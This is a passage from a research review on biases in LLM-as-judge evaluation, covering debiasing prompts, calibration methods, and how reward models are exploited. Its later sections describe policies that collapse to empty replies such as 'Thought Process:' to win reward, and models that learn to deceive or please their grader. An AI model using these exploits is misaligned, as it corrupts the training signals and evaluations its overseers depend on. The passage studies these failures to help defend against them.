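With the standard prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer in 106 of the 500 authority examples. The warning corrected 62 of these errors and introduced about three new ones. Self-critique corrected only 28 but introduced no new errors.

Self-critique usually failed for reasons other than the judge accepting the citation as true. In one example, the question was what link Andrew Wakefield's *Lancet* paper on autism confirmed. The correct answer hesitantly stated that there is no link between the MMR vaccine and autism, while the wrong one stated that Wakefield documented a link. When the judge reviewed its choice of the wrong answer, it wrote that the paper was fraudulent and had confirmed nothing. But it also wrote that the wrong answer addressed the question more directly, so relevance could explain the choice as well as authority could.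 It concluded that the verdict was unbiased and kept it.

The critic has to decide whether bias influenced the verdict, not whether the verdict is right, which makes this mistake more likely. The standard prompt forbids the judge from explaining its choice, so the critic sees only which answer the judge chose and has to guess why. The critic is also instructed to answer "No" in ambiguous cases, and almost any verdict can be explained without bias.

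Lord and his colleagues asked people how the evidence would have looked with the opposite result, rather than whether they were biased. People can answer the first question without knowing what influenced them. A closer equivalent for a judge, which Yin and colleagues didn't test, would be a prompt asking for the best reasons why the other answer might be correct. In the Wakefield example, the critic had already written down the decisive reason.

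Self-preference doesn't explain the errors that remained after Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed its own verdicts. Telling it that the verdict came from another model changed its accuracy after the review by at most 0.8 points.

### Did the warning cure a bias or explain the task?

Yin and colleagues suggest that strong models have knowledge of cognitive biases but don't use it unless prompted. If so, the warning alerted the judge to a mistake it was about to make. The test setup gives this some support. The standard prompt already told the judge to focus on factual correctness, and the authority questions come from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. A strong model can often answer these questions on its own, so the citation seems to have distracted the judge from judging factual correctness, which it had been told to do and could have done.

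The other reading is that the warning described the task better. References are often a sign of quality, so a judge that gives them some weight isn't necessarily making a mistake. The authority warning said that references might be fake, that casual answers could still be correct, and that the judge should ignore tone and citations. This is more like giving an examiner a clearer marking scheme than telling people about a weakness in their thinking.

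The standard prompt also told the judge to avoid any potential bias and be as objective as possible. That is close to the instruction that failed in the death penalty experiment, and Claude Opus 4.6 still got a fifth of the authority pairs wrong with it. The improvement came from adding detail about what to disregard.

In another experiment in the same study, Yin and colleagues asked the critic to look for "any systematic bias", without naming one. This raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on verbosity from 94.0% to only 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when the prompt named verbosity. On authority, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.8%, compared with 84.4% when the prompt named authority. A prompt that defined all seven biases without saying which one applied did nearly as well as the specific prompt on both. Most of the benefit on these two biases therefore came from information about which features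 not to trust. The study's conclusion that a general self-critique is nearly as effective as a specific one holds for position and sentiment, but not for verbosity and authority.

The new tests also can't show whether a warning goes too far. Let $d$ be the advantage that the correct answer has on content, $b$ the pull of a citation, and $w$ the push that a warning gives against answers with citations. If the wrong answer has the citation, the judge chooses correctly when

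$$d-b+w>0.$$

If the correct answer has it, the condition is

$$d+b-w>0.$$

Suppose a judge scores the correct answer $d$ higher than the wrong one when neither cites sources, citations add $b$ to an answer's score, and a warning about citations subtracts $w$ from the score of an answer that has them. The ideal warning has $w=b$, so that citations don't affect the verdict. But in the authority test only wrong answers received invented citations, so a stronger warning can only improve the judge's score on the test. For example, let $d$ be 0.3 and $b$ be 0.5. Without a warning, the judge prefers a wrong answer with citations to a correct one without them. When $w$ is 0.5, it chooses the correct answer whichever one has the citations. When $w$ is 1, it still rejects wrong answers with citations, but it also rejects correct ones with citations. The confidence and formatting tests have the same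 problem. Before relying on a warning, an evaluator should therefore try it on pairs in which the better answer has the feature it warns about.

Yin and colleagues' warnings both describe the bias and give the judge information about the task. Two other prompts could test these separately. One would describe authority bias as a known weakness of LLM judges without saying what to ignore, and should work if awareness of the bias helps. The other would say that someone had added the references at random, without mentioning bias, and should work if the judge lacked information about the task.

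The effect of warning judges about authority cues counts against the human analogy under either explanation. If the warning worked by making judges aware of the bias, they differ from people, who often stay biased after a warning. If it only explained the task, the judges may have had little bias to begin with. The result fits a model that learned the preference from text or ratings and also learned to follow instructions. However, warnings about length and formatting helped judges as little as warnings usually help people, and a warning had no effect on GPT-3.5's preference for certain answer letters. The comparison between judges and people is also indirect, because the human experiments used different warnings and tasks.

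### Evidence from decision tasks

Most other studies of debiasing prompts use decision tasks, in which a model chooses between gambles or estimates a risk. Their results may not carry over to judging, but they show how a reasonable-sounding warning can backfire.

*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve models released between 2022 and 2024 on classic questions from psychology. In one scenario, the model has received $1,000 and chooses between a certain $500 more and an even chance of winning $1,000 or nothing. In another, it has received $2,000 and chooses between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Counting the money already received, both scenarios offer a certain $1,500 or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so a consistent person should make the same choice in both. People tend to take the certain amount in the first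 scenario and gamble in the second.

One sentence asking the model to think of itself as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by about four percentage points on questions about preferences and three on questions about beliefs. A longer prompt added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings on how people make such choices, ending with an instruction to avoid these mistakes. On three questions about risk, the share of rational answers was about 29 points lower with the longer prompt than with the one-sentence prompt, and the share of human-like answers was about 20 points higher.

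Bini and colleagues blame information overload. Another possibility is that the summary made human choices more likely by describing them at length, since a language model tends to continue a text in keeping with what came before. The researchers did not separate these explanations. Either way, the result counts against the idea that models need only be reminded of what they know about biases. Reading the summary might not help a person, but it would probably not make their choices so much worse.

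A four-step procedure for calculating each option's expected value to the investor didn't help either. The share of rational answers fell by about ten points, though not significantly in the statistical sense. The study's sample prompt may explain part of the failure. It asks for the choice before the explanation, so a model that follows the format chooses before it writes out any calculation.

More advanced models were more rational on questions about beliefs, such as how much to trust a small sample, but more human-like on questions about preferences. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback contributes to the second trend. If so, the bias is inherited from people, and stronger models may still have it.

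Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on four groups of tasks, with and without debiasing instructions. On problems about probability and decisions, telling the models to think carefully and rely only on objective facts lowered average accuracy by 4.4%. It made them less sensitive to framing but more prone to hyperbolic discounting (overvaluing immediate rewards) and mental accounting (treating money differently depending on its source or purpose). On ambiguous questions about social groups, where the right answer is that there isn't enough information, a warning against stereotypes raised accuracy by 5.9%.

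In one of the four groups, a judging task, the model compared two answers after reading that their order was random and irrelevant. The instruction had almost no effect, and both accuracy and independence from position fell by about 1%. The largest improvement, 40.5%, came on opinion questions where the models had chosen the first option far too often. But in Huang and colleagues' example, the debiased prompt also lists the options in a different order, so the improvement may come from changing the task rather than from the instruction.

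Hills took a technique directly from research on people, which is to have them consider why they might be wrong. He asked GPT-4o a question and followed its reply with "could you be wrong?" When asked to assign each word in a list to Sara or John, the model gave "home" and "family" to Sara and "career" and "salary" to John. After the follow-up, it said that it had relied on traditional stereotypes and offered to revise the list. The model also answered a question about a disease of an invented organ as though the disease existed, but after the follow-up it said that the disease appeared to be fictional.

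Hills ran each example more than ten times with similar results. He argues that a model can evaluate an answer only after writing it out, and that the follow-up prompt brings in knowledge the model didn't use in its first reply. This explanation is plausible, and his prompt is about the answer itself, unlike Yin and colleagues' critic prompt. But Hills didn't measure accuracy, and he chose cases in which the first reply was poor. A model that responds "yes, I could be wrong" to every follow-up would seem to do just as well on these cases. Testing whether the prompt helps a judge requires cases where its first verdict was right as well as cases where it was wrong, to see whether it changes only the wrong ones.

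### Reasoning, rubrics and repeated verdicts

An evaluator can also change the judging procedure without mentioning bias. Soumik tested five judges with nine strategies, including a plain prompt, a scoring rubric, step-by-step reasoning, and a majority vote over several runs. A combined strategy used reasoning and a rubric, asked for a verdict with the answers in each order, and declared a tie if the two verdicts disagreed. The table shows how often three of these strategies matched the reference verdicts. On MT-Bench, those verdicts came from people. LLMBar consists of difficult pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal.

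| Judge | MT-Bench: plain | Reasoning | Combined | LLMBar: plain | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

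Reasoning never lowered agreement, though most of the gains were small. The combined strategy helped three judges on MT-Bench and hurt three on LLMBar. One reason is that every LLMBar pair has a better answer, so a judge that defaults to a tie there is always wrong. On MT-Bench, people had declared a tie in 24% of the pairs.

These judges date from 2024 and 2025, but the comparison is useful because it tracks individual biases as well as overall accuracy. The largest bias was a preference for markdown, which four of the five judges showed much more strongly than people did. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose markdown 53% of the time.

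The human rate of 57% is uncertain. One of the two raters was Soumik, and the raters agreed on only 53% of the pairs. With 60 verdicts, the true rate could easily be 45% or 70%. The preference for markdown also varied by subject. Claude Sonnet 4 chose markdown in every math pair but had no overall preference in creative writing. Headings and lists may make a technical answer easier to use, so part of the preference could be reasonable.

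Reasoning reduced the preference for markdown more consistently than the other strategies, but most of the preference remained. On Soumik's scale, where 1 means always choosing markdown, it fell from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. If the preference were a shortcut caused by too little reasoning, it should have shrunk more. The result fits better with a preference learned from ratings.

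Reasoning also strengthened the bias toward longer answers. GPT-4o was nearly neutral between a short answer and a padded version of it (−0.04), but favored the padded version by 0.26 when it reasoned first. Claude Sonnet 4 went from −0.12 to 0.06. Soumik suggests that elaborate prompts may make longer answers seem more thorough. Longer reasoning also fails against some nearly empty answers, which the next section covers.

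For format bias, Soumik recommends removing formatting differences, such as headings, before the judge sees the answers, so that it can't reward them. This is a way of changing the task, which is often the approach that works best on people. It transfers well to LLM judges because it doesn't depend on how people or models think.

### Corrections that assume no psychology

Some methods leave the prompt alone and correct the judge's internal state or its output. Huang and colleagues steered two models away from a bias by subtracting an internal direction linked to it, much as Xu and colleagues did with judges. This reduced the share of biased responses by 26% to 32%. But random directions also reduced it, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. Much of the effect may therefore come from disturbing the model rather than removing anything specific to the bias. The settings that worked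 best against probability and decision biases also lowered Qwen's scores on other tests by 19 points.

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) corrects the output instead. Its method, CaLLM, starts from the judge's confidence that people will prefer the first answer. A judge is well calibrated if people prefer the first answer in 60% of the cases where its confidence is 60%. But a judge can be well calibrated on average and still be biased.

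Suppose that a judge is 60% confident in the first answer for each of 200 pairs. In 100 of them the first answer is longer, and people prefer it 45% of the time. In the other 100 it is shorter, and people prefer it 75% of the time. The average is 60%, so the judge looks well calibrated, although it overrates long answers and underrates short ones. Multicalibration requires the confidence to be right within each group as well. The paper measures the bias for a group $g$ by the largest gap between what people chose and what the judge expected:

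$$\text{bias}_g=\max_{I}\left|\bar{Y}_{g,I}-\bar{f}_{g,I}\right|.$$

Here $I$ is a range of confidence, such as 50% to 70%. Among the pairs in group $g$ where the judge's confidence falls in that range, $\bar{Y}_{g,I}$ is the share in which people prefer the first answer, and $\bar{f}_{g,I}$ is the judge's average confidence. In the example, the bias is 0.15 in both groups.

CaLLM works as follows.

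1. The judge compares each pair once and states its confidence.
2. A language model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. CaLLM subtracts one embedding from the other and compresses the result.
3. Using pairs for which human choices are available, an algorithm searches for groups in which the judge's confidence is too high or too low. It can find groups that nobody has named.
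4. The algorithm adjusts the confidence in those groups and keeps searching for remaining errors.
5. The evaluator applies the same adjustments to new pairs.

In the example, the corrected confidence is 45% when the first answer is longer and 75% when it is shorter. The judge therefore switches to the second answer when the first is longer, which raises its accuracy on those pairs from 45% to 55% and its overall accuracy from 60% to 65%. The paper proves that, in general, perfect multicalibration raises accuracy by at least the average of $|2f^{*}-1|$ over all pairs, where $f^{*}$ is the corrected confidence and pairs whose verdict doesn't change count as zero. Here half the verdicts change and the term is 0.10 for each of them, so the average is 0.05.

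In tests on five sets of human preferences, with Meta's open model Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge, CaLLM reduced the median calibration error by about 64% for groups based on position, 60% for length and 46% for the judge's own model family. Methods designed for particular biases, including averaging over both orders and length control, reduced it by at most 36%, 22% and 31%, respectively. CaLLM also raised accuracy by 4.6 points on average. Human labels gave it an advantage over several of the other methods, which don't use them, but it also beat simpler calibration methods that used the same labels.

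Naming a bias helped here too. When the researchers gave the algorithm a column recording which answer was longer, the remaining length-related error fell by about another third on average. The judge never received this information, so awareness of the bias can't explain the improvement. The improvement came from specifying which feature the correction procedure should check, and a warning in a prompt may sometimes help for the same reason.

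CaLLM needs many human choices, and its gains were largest on the datasets with tens of thousands of them. It also takes those choices as correct. If raters favor lists for poor reasons, CaLLM will make the judge favor lists as much as they do. It doesn't identify the cause of a preference either, since it would make the same adjustment whether the preference came from raters, the base model or the answer tokens. Because the adjustments are learned from ordinary pairs of answers, they may offer little protection against unusual answers, such as those a chatbot may find when it is trained to maximize a judge's score.

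## Did the cognitive framing hide how easily reward models can be exploited?

In 2025, the judge in a training run rewarded answers with nothing in them, and the model being trained learned to write little else. Unlike a preference for long or confident answers, this failure was not in the bias catalogues. The cognitive framing may be to blame, since people looking for human biases may not think to test a judge with a blank answer. That depends on how the failure works and what kind of test would have caught it.

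### How the failure came to light

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the run, which used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 30,000 questions with reference answers. A much larger judge, Qwen2.5-72B, read each question, the model's reply and the reference answer. If the reply's final answer matched the reference, the judge output YES and the model earned a reward of 1. Otherwise, the judge output NO and the model earned nothing. This ought to be easier than most judging, because the judge doesn't have to know the answer.

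During the run, the replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The researchers then gave the trained model 5,000 new questions. In 94% of cases its whole reply was "Thought Process:", and nearly all the rest were similar openers, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these replies correct.

To see how common the weakness was, the researchers took ten replies with no content: a blank space, three punctuation marks, and six opening phrases, including "Solution" in four languages. They submitted each one as the answer to every question in five test sets, three of them in mathematics. Since none of them answers anything, the share that a judge accepts is its false positive rate. The prompt for general-purpose judges already included an instruction to output NO if a solution was unclear or incomplete.

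| Judge | Agreement with people (kappa) | Empty answers accepted, average | Highest rate for one input on one test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.88 | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.81 | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 76.9% | 92.0% |

Two other commercial models, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, did better, averaging 6.0% and 12.4%. But Claude accepted a blank space as a correct answer to 57.7% of the questions in MATH, a set of high-school competition problems.

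### How a judge can agree with people and still accept a blank

Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people more closely than Qwen2.5-7B did, yet it was five times as likely to accept an empty answer. Both results can hold because they were measured on different kinds of answers. To measure agreement, five of the researchers marked a chatbot's 500 attempts to solve the problems and took the majority verdict. Such attempts contain working and a final answer. A judge can be very good at comparing those answers with a reference and still wrongly accept a reply that has no answer to compare.

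Cohen's kappa corrects the rate of agreement, $p_o$, for the agreement $p_e$ that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

Suppose half of the 500 replies are correct and the judge accepts about half. Then $p_e$ is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.88 means that the judge and people agree on 94% of replies. Now add five empty replies, of which the judge accepts three. Agreement falls to 93.5% and kappa to 0.87, a drop that would be easy to miss. After the collapsed run, though, nearly every reply was empty and the judge accepted 90% of them. On those replies it agreed with people 10% of the time, and its kappa was zero.

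So the agreement score was accurate for the answers that existed before training. Training then changed which answers the judge saw.

### Why training finds the empty answer

If a policy (the model in training) solves 40% of its problems and the judge makes no mistakes on real attempts, a real attempt gets an average reward of 0.40. If the judge also accepts empty answers 67% of the time, an empty answer gets an average of 0.67. Training then favours empty answers, even if the policy has no understanding of the judge.

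In principle a correct answer still earns more than an empty one, because the judge always accepts correct answers. But to produce them, the policy has to learn to solve the problems it now fails, and each may require something different. An empty answer requires no such learning and can earn reward on any of them. It is also easy to produce, because real solutions often begin with "Solution" or "Thought process:" and the policy only has to stop there.

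Empty replies would spread by the same rule as lists do when lists earn a bonus. If $p$ is the share of empty replies and $t$ the amount of training, then the odds of an empty reply grow as

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\propto e^{(0.67-0.40)\,t}.$$

If one reply in a thousand is empty at the start, the share of empty replies takes about 17 units of training to reach 10% and another 16 to reach 90%. A developer who samples replies would see almost nothing wrong for the first half of that time. The policy may also improve in the meantime, and if it solves more than 67% of the problems before the empty replies take over, the incentive reverses. A judge that ruins a weak policy can therefore be safe for a strong one.

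The average over the ten inputs understates the danger, because a policy needs only the one that works best. A policy that solves 40% of problems would gain nothing from empty answers at Claude 4 Sonnet's average rate of 12.4%, but it would gain at Claude's rate for a blank space on MATH. A bias test estimates a judge's average behavior over a collected set of answers, $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D}[\,\cdot\,]$. Training pushes the policy towards the highest-reward answer it can write, $\max_y r(y)$, which may not be in that set.

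The pattern of a judge's errors matters as much as their number. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", and built one grader that accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, this grader accepted 83–85% of its student model's wrong answers to the training questions, because the student had memorised which wrong answers were rewarded. On new questions it accepted 35–36%, no more than chance. But when a grader rewarded length, which is part of an answer's form, the trained models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. An opener with nothing after it is purely a form, which would explain why the collapsed model wrote "Thought Process:" on questions it had never seen.

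### What the fixes suggest about the cause

If judges accept empty answers because of a mental shortcut, more reasoning should help. If the cause is the prompt or the training data, changing those should help more. The table gives the average false positive rates, in percent, from Zhao and colleagues' experiments. "Reasoning" means the judge reasoned step by step five times and the majority verdict was used.

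| Test set | 72B: standard | Reasoning | No question in prompt | 7B: standard | Reasoning | No question in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-subject | 51.4 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 34.6 | 0.2 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 34.5 | 50.1 | 15.2 | 23.9 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | 87.6 | 95.5 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 87.6 | 0.7 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 81.0 | 2.8 | 22.1 | 51.6 | 6.1 |
| AIME (olympiad-level maths) | 54.0 | 38.1 | 0.0 | 3.9 | 4.2 | 0.0 |
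| Average | 66.8 | 50.9 | 11.6 | 12.6 | 40.4 | 1.9 |

Reasoning with voting lowered the larger judge's average and more than tripled the smaller one's. Voting alone can increase errors. If a judge accepts an answer it should reject in 70% of its runs, the majority of five independent runs accepts it 84% of the time. The five runs here were probably too similar for that to matter much, but the experiment changed reasoning and voting together, so we can't be sure.

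Zhao and colleagues suggest that large judges did so badly because they sometimes solve the problem themselves and compare their own solution with the reference. They had noticed Claude 4 Sonnet doing this despite its instructions. A judge that does this will find a match and output YES, whatever the reply contained. The researchers call this a hypothesis, but it explains much of the table. When the 72B judge can't see the question, it has nothing to solve, and its false positive rate on GSM8K falls from 87.6% to zero. Asking the 7B judge to reason gives it room to solve the problem. Its rate then jumps on grade-school maths, which it can do, but hardly changes on olympiad problems, most of which should be too hard for it. The 72B judge's standard rates also fall as the problems get harder, from 87.6% to 78.7% to 54.0%, and o1's fall from 17.6% to 6.3% to 0.4%.

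This explanation is incomplete. Llama 3 70B accepted slightly more empty answers as the problems got harder (83.4%, 87.7%, 89.1%), and Claude, the model that prompted the idea, also accepted more (4.7%, 25.6%, 28.2%). On NaturalReasoning, the 72B judge still accepted half of the empty answers without seeing the question. Something else must cause those acceptances, and nobody has identified it. Removing the question can also obscure what an answer means, and the researchers recommend it only for maths.

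The most effective fix was to train the judge on examples of replies it should reject. The researchers had another model write step-by-step solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled each one NO. They added these to an existing set of 160,000 labelled replies and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the combined set. The resulting judge had an average false positive rate of 0.1% and a kappa of 0.90 with people. It also learned to reject lone punctuation marks, even though the added examples were full sentences.

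Most of the improvement didn't come from the fragments, so the result supports the artifact diagnosis less clearly than it first appears to. Other researchers had fine-tuned the same model on the 160,000 ordinary replies alone, and this cut the average rate from 12.6% to 1.1%. Adding the fragments helped mainly with the worst case, which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. The labels for the ordinary replies came from Qwen2.5-72B, the judge that had accepted "Thought Process:" in the failed run. A model trained on those labels was far more robust than Qwen2.5-72B itself, which suggests that the weakness lay in how the large judge handled the task and not in its verdicts on real attempts.

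Fine-tuning doesn't always help. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, independently found the same kind of failure, also through a training run. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter judge to check maths answers, which raised its precision on a fixed test from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. When they used this judge as a reward, the policy began to exploit it with meaningless replies after about 450 steps. At its best, this policy averaged 55.6% on maths tests, compared with 57.3% for one trained with the judge before fine-tuning. A different judge, which gave its verdict without writing any reasoning, stayed close to GPT-4o's verdicts throughout.

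In Huang and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-72B accepted replies consisting of an empty symbol only 0.4% of the time. They mention adding the question to the prompt for the fine-tuned judges, which suggests that the other judges' prompts left it out. If so, their result agrees with what Zhao and colleagues found when they removed the question. Either way, a false positive rate depends on the prompt as well as the judge.

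### A case in which the human name came with a working fix

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) studied judges that have no reference answer and described their failure with a term from psychology. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered grade-school maths questions, judged its own answers, and trained on those verdicts. Zhou kept the model's accuracy low by preventing it from reasoning at length. Over two rounds, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%.

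The gap between the two shares follows from the judge's error rates. If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, FPR the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and FNR the share of right answers it rejects, then

$$\text{accepted}-a=(1-a)\,\text{FPR}-a\,\text{FNR}\;\le\;1-a.$$

A policy that is right 20% of the time can inflate its score by up to 80 points, and this one came within a few points of that. At 90% accuracy, the most it could gain would be 10. Unlike the empty answers, these were tidy solutions with wrong results, and judges from other model families accepted them too. Even when judges from three families had to agree unanimously, they accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

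Zhou calls the cause anchoring, because seeing an answer pulled the judge towards it. The judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when told to recompute the problem independently, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. People get similar advice about anchoring, to settle on their own estimate before looking at someone else's, so here the diagnosis pointed to a highly effective fix.

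But the fix doesn't depend on that diagnosis. A judge that accepts only answers matching one it reached independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was 7% here. This holds for any judge, much as averaging over both orders cancels position bias whatever the cause. The fix stops working when the judge gets too many problems wrong itself. On programming problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge did worse when it had to commit to its own solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong.

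Solving the problem fixed Zhou's judge but apparently broke the one in the collapsed run. The results differed because of what each judge compared. Zhou's judge compared its solution with the policy's answer, so an empty reply would have failed. If the hypothesis is right, the other judge compared its solution with the reference and ignored the policy's reply.

An instruction to recompute also failed where requiring a set order of steps succeeded. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports something similar from production systems. Four rewordings of a judge's instructions did not improve its agreement with reference scores on code quality, but having it give reasons before the score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. This is weak support because the original prompt had reached 46.3%, a difference of three codebases out of 54. A model had also supplied 39 of the reference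 scores.

### Do the judges of 2026 hold up better?

The judges that accepted blank answers date from 2024 and 2025. More recent studies examine other weaknesses, so they don't measure how often a current judge would accept a lone colon. They do show that scores on a fixed test are still a poor guide to what happens in training.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, fine-tuned judges to imitate a stronger one, gpt-oss-120b. A 14-billion-parameter judge that gave scores without reasoning reached an agreement of 0.88 with gpt-oss-120b, and a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first reached 0.86. Policies trained with non-reasoning judges earned ever higher rewards while gpt-oss-120b rated them worse and worse. Policies trained with reasoning judges also earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but inspection showed that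 they had learned to deceive it. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter model, also deceived GPT-4.1 and won about 90% of its comparisons on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, ahead of several much stronger models.

Wahi's judges belonged to a frontier model family released in 2026. In one case, an automatic optimiser raised the share of explanations that passed a judge's check from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the wording the judge preferred, but the system it was tuning got no better at finding defects. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) likewise found that features associated with undetected cheating became more common when a judge monitored training. The model being trained may also come to pursue a favourable verdict for its own sake, since Højmark and colleagues found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive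 Beliefs* (2026) that reinforcement learning can teach models to please their grader.

A judge can harm the model it trains even when that model doesn't exploit it. In one of Yue and Vance's experiments, a judge built on Qwen3.5-9B rejected 11 of 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. It gave "Rome" a 96% chance of being right for the Roman Republic, but the researchers had set a strict threshold to discourage guessing. After training, Llama-3.1-8B answered "I don't know" for 98% of the 187 capitals of former states it could name before, none of which had appeared in training. When the researchers blocked those words, it gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had declined to name.

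This doesn't show up in the usual averages. Per 100 new questions, models trained with such judges refused 25.5 that they could have answered, compared with 26.6 for models trained with equally strict random rejections. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges shared the same doubt. A much stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused no such loss, so capability seems to matter here.

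### Did the catalogues draw attention away?

Neither of the two catalogues, CoBBLEr and CALM, includes an answer with no content. An evaluator could therefore have run every test in both and learned nothing about the weakness that ruined the training run.

It is much harder to show that the catalogues of biases caused the oversight. Some researchers were attacking judges while others were cataloguing biases. Zhao and colleagues cite two such attacks from 2024. Raina and colleagues raised the scores of poor answers by adding short phrases, and Zheng and colleagues scored highly on judge-based benchmarks with nonsense. But the researchers attacking judges hadn't reported that a judge given the right answer would accept a blank response either. Two groups came across this in training runs. Nobody has shown that developers skipped other tests because a judge had passed a bias benchmark.

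A more serious problem is that, under the catalogues' definition, a judge is biased only if irrelevant changes to an answer alter its score. The empty answers show the opposite fault, where the score stays the same after everything relevant is removed. A judge that gave every answer full marks would count as unbiased. Renaming the biases without reference to people would not have fixed the definition.

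Defenders of the catalogues can reply that the studies were meant to test whether judges compare ordinary answers fairly, a setting in which nobody is training a model against the judge. This is a good defence of the original studies, but a weaker one of using them to choose a reward model. The two uses are also no longer clearly separate, as the 8-billion-parameter model with the 90% win rate shows.

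The human analogy could still cover this failure if "it looks like a solution" is itself a heuristic, but the evidence for that is mixed. People do respond to the form of a reason. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues found that people let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier almost as often for an empty reason, "because I have to make copies", as for a real one. If LLM judges respond to the look of a solution, openers such as "Solution" should fool them more often than a blank space does. Qwen2.5-72B fit this prediction on olympiad problems, accepting "Solution" 90.9% of the time and a blank 17.9%. But on MATH, Claude 4 Sonnet accepted "Solution" 32.2% of the time and a blank 57.7%, and Llama 3 70B also accepted the blank more often. We would also expect careful reasoning to help and hiding the question to make little difference, because the reply looks the same without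 it. For Qwen2.5-7B, both expectations were wrong.

A different idea from psychology, acquiescence, would have been more useful. Survey researchers have long known that some people agree with almost any statement, and they detect this habit by including statements that contradict each other. Someone applying the idea to LLM judges would have tested them with answers that no one should accept, and would have found the problem without a failed training run. But the idea wouldn't have led them to take the question out of the prompt.
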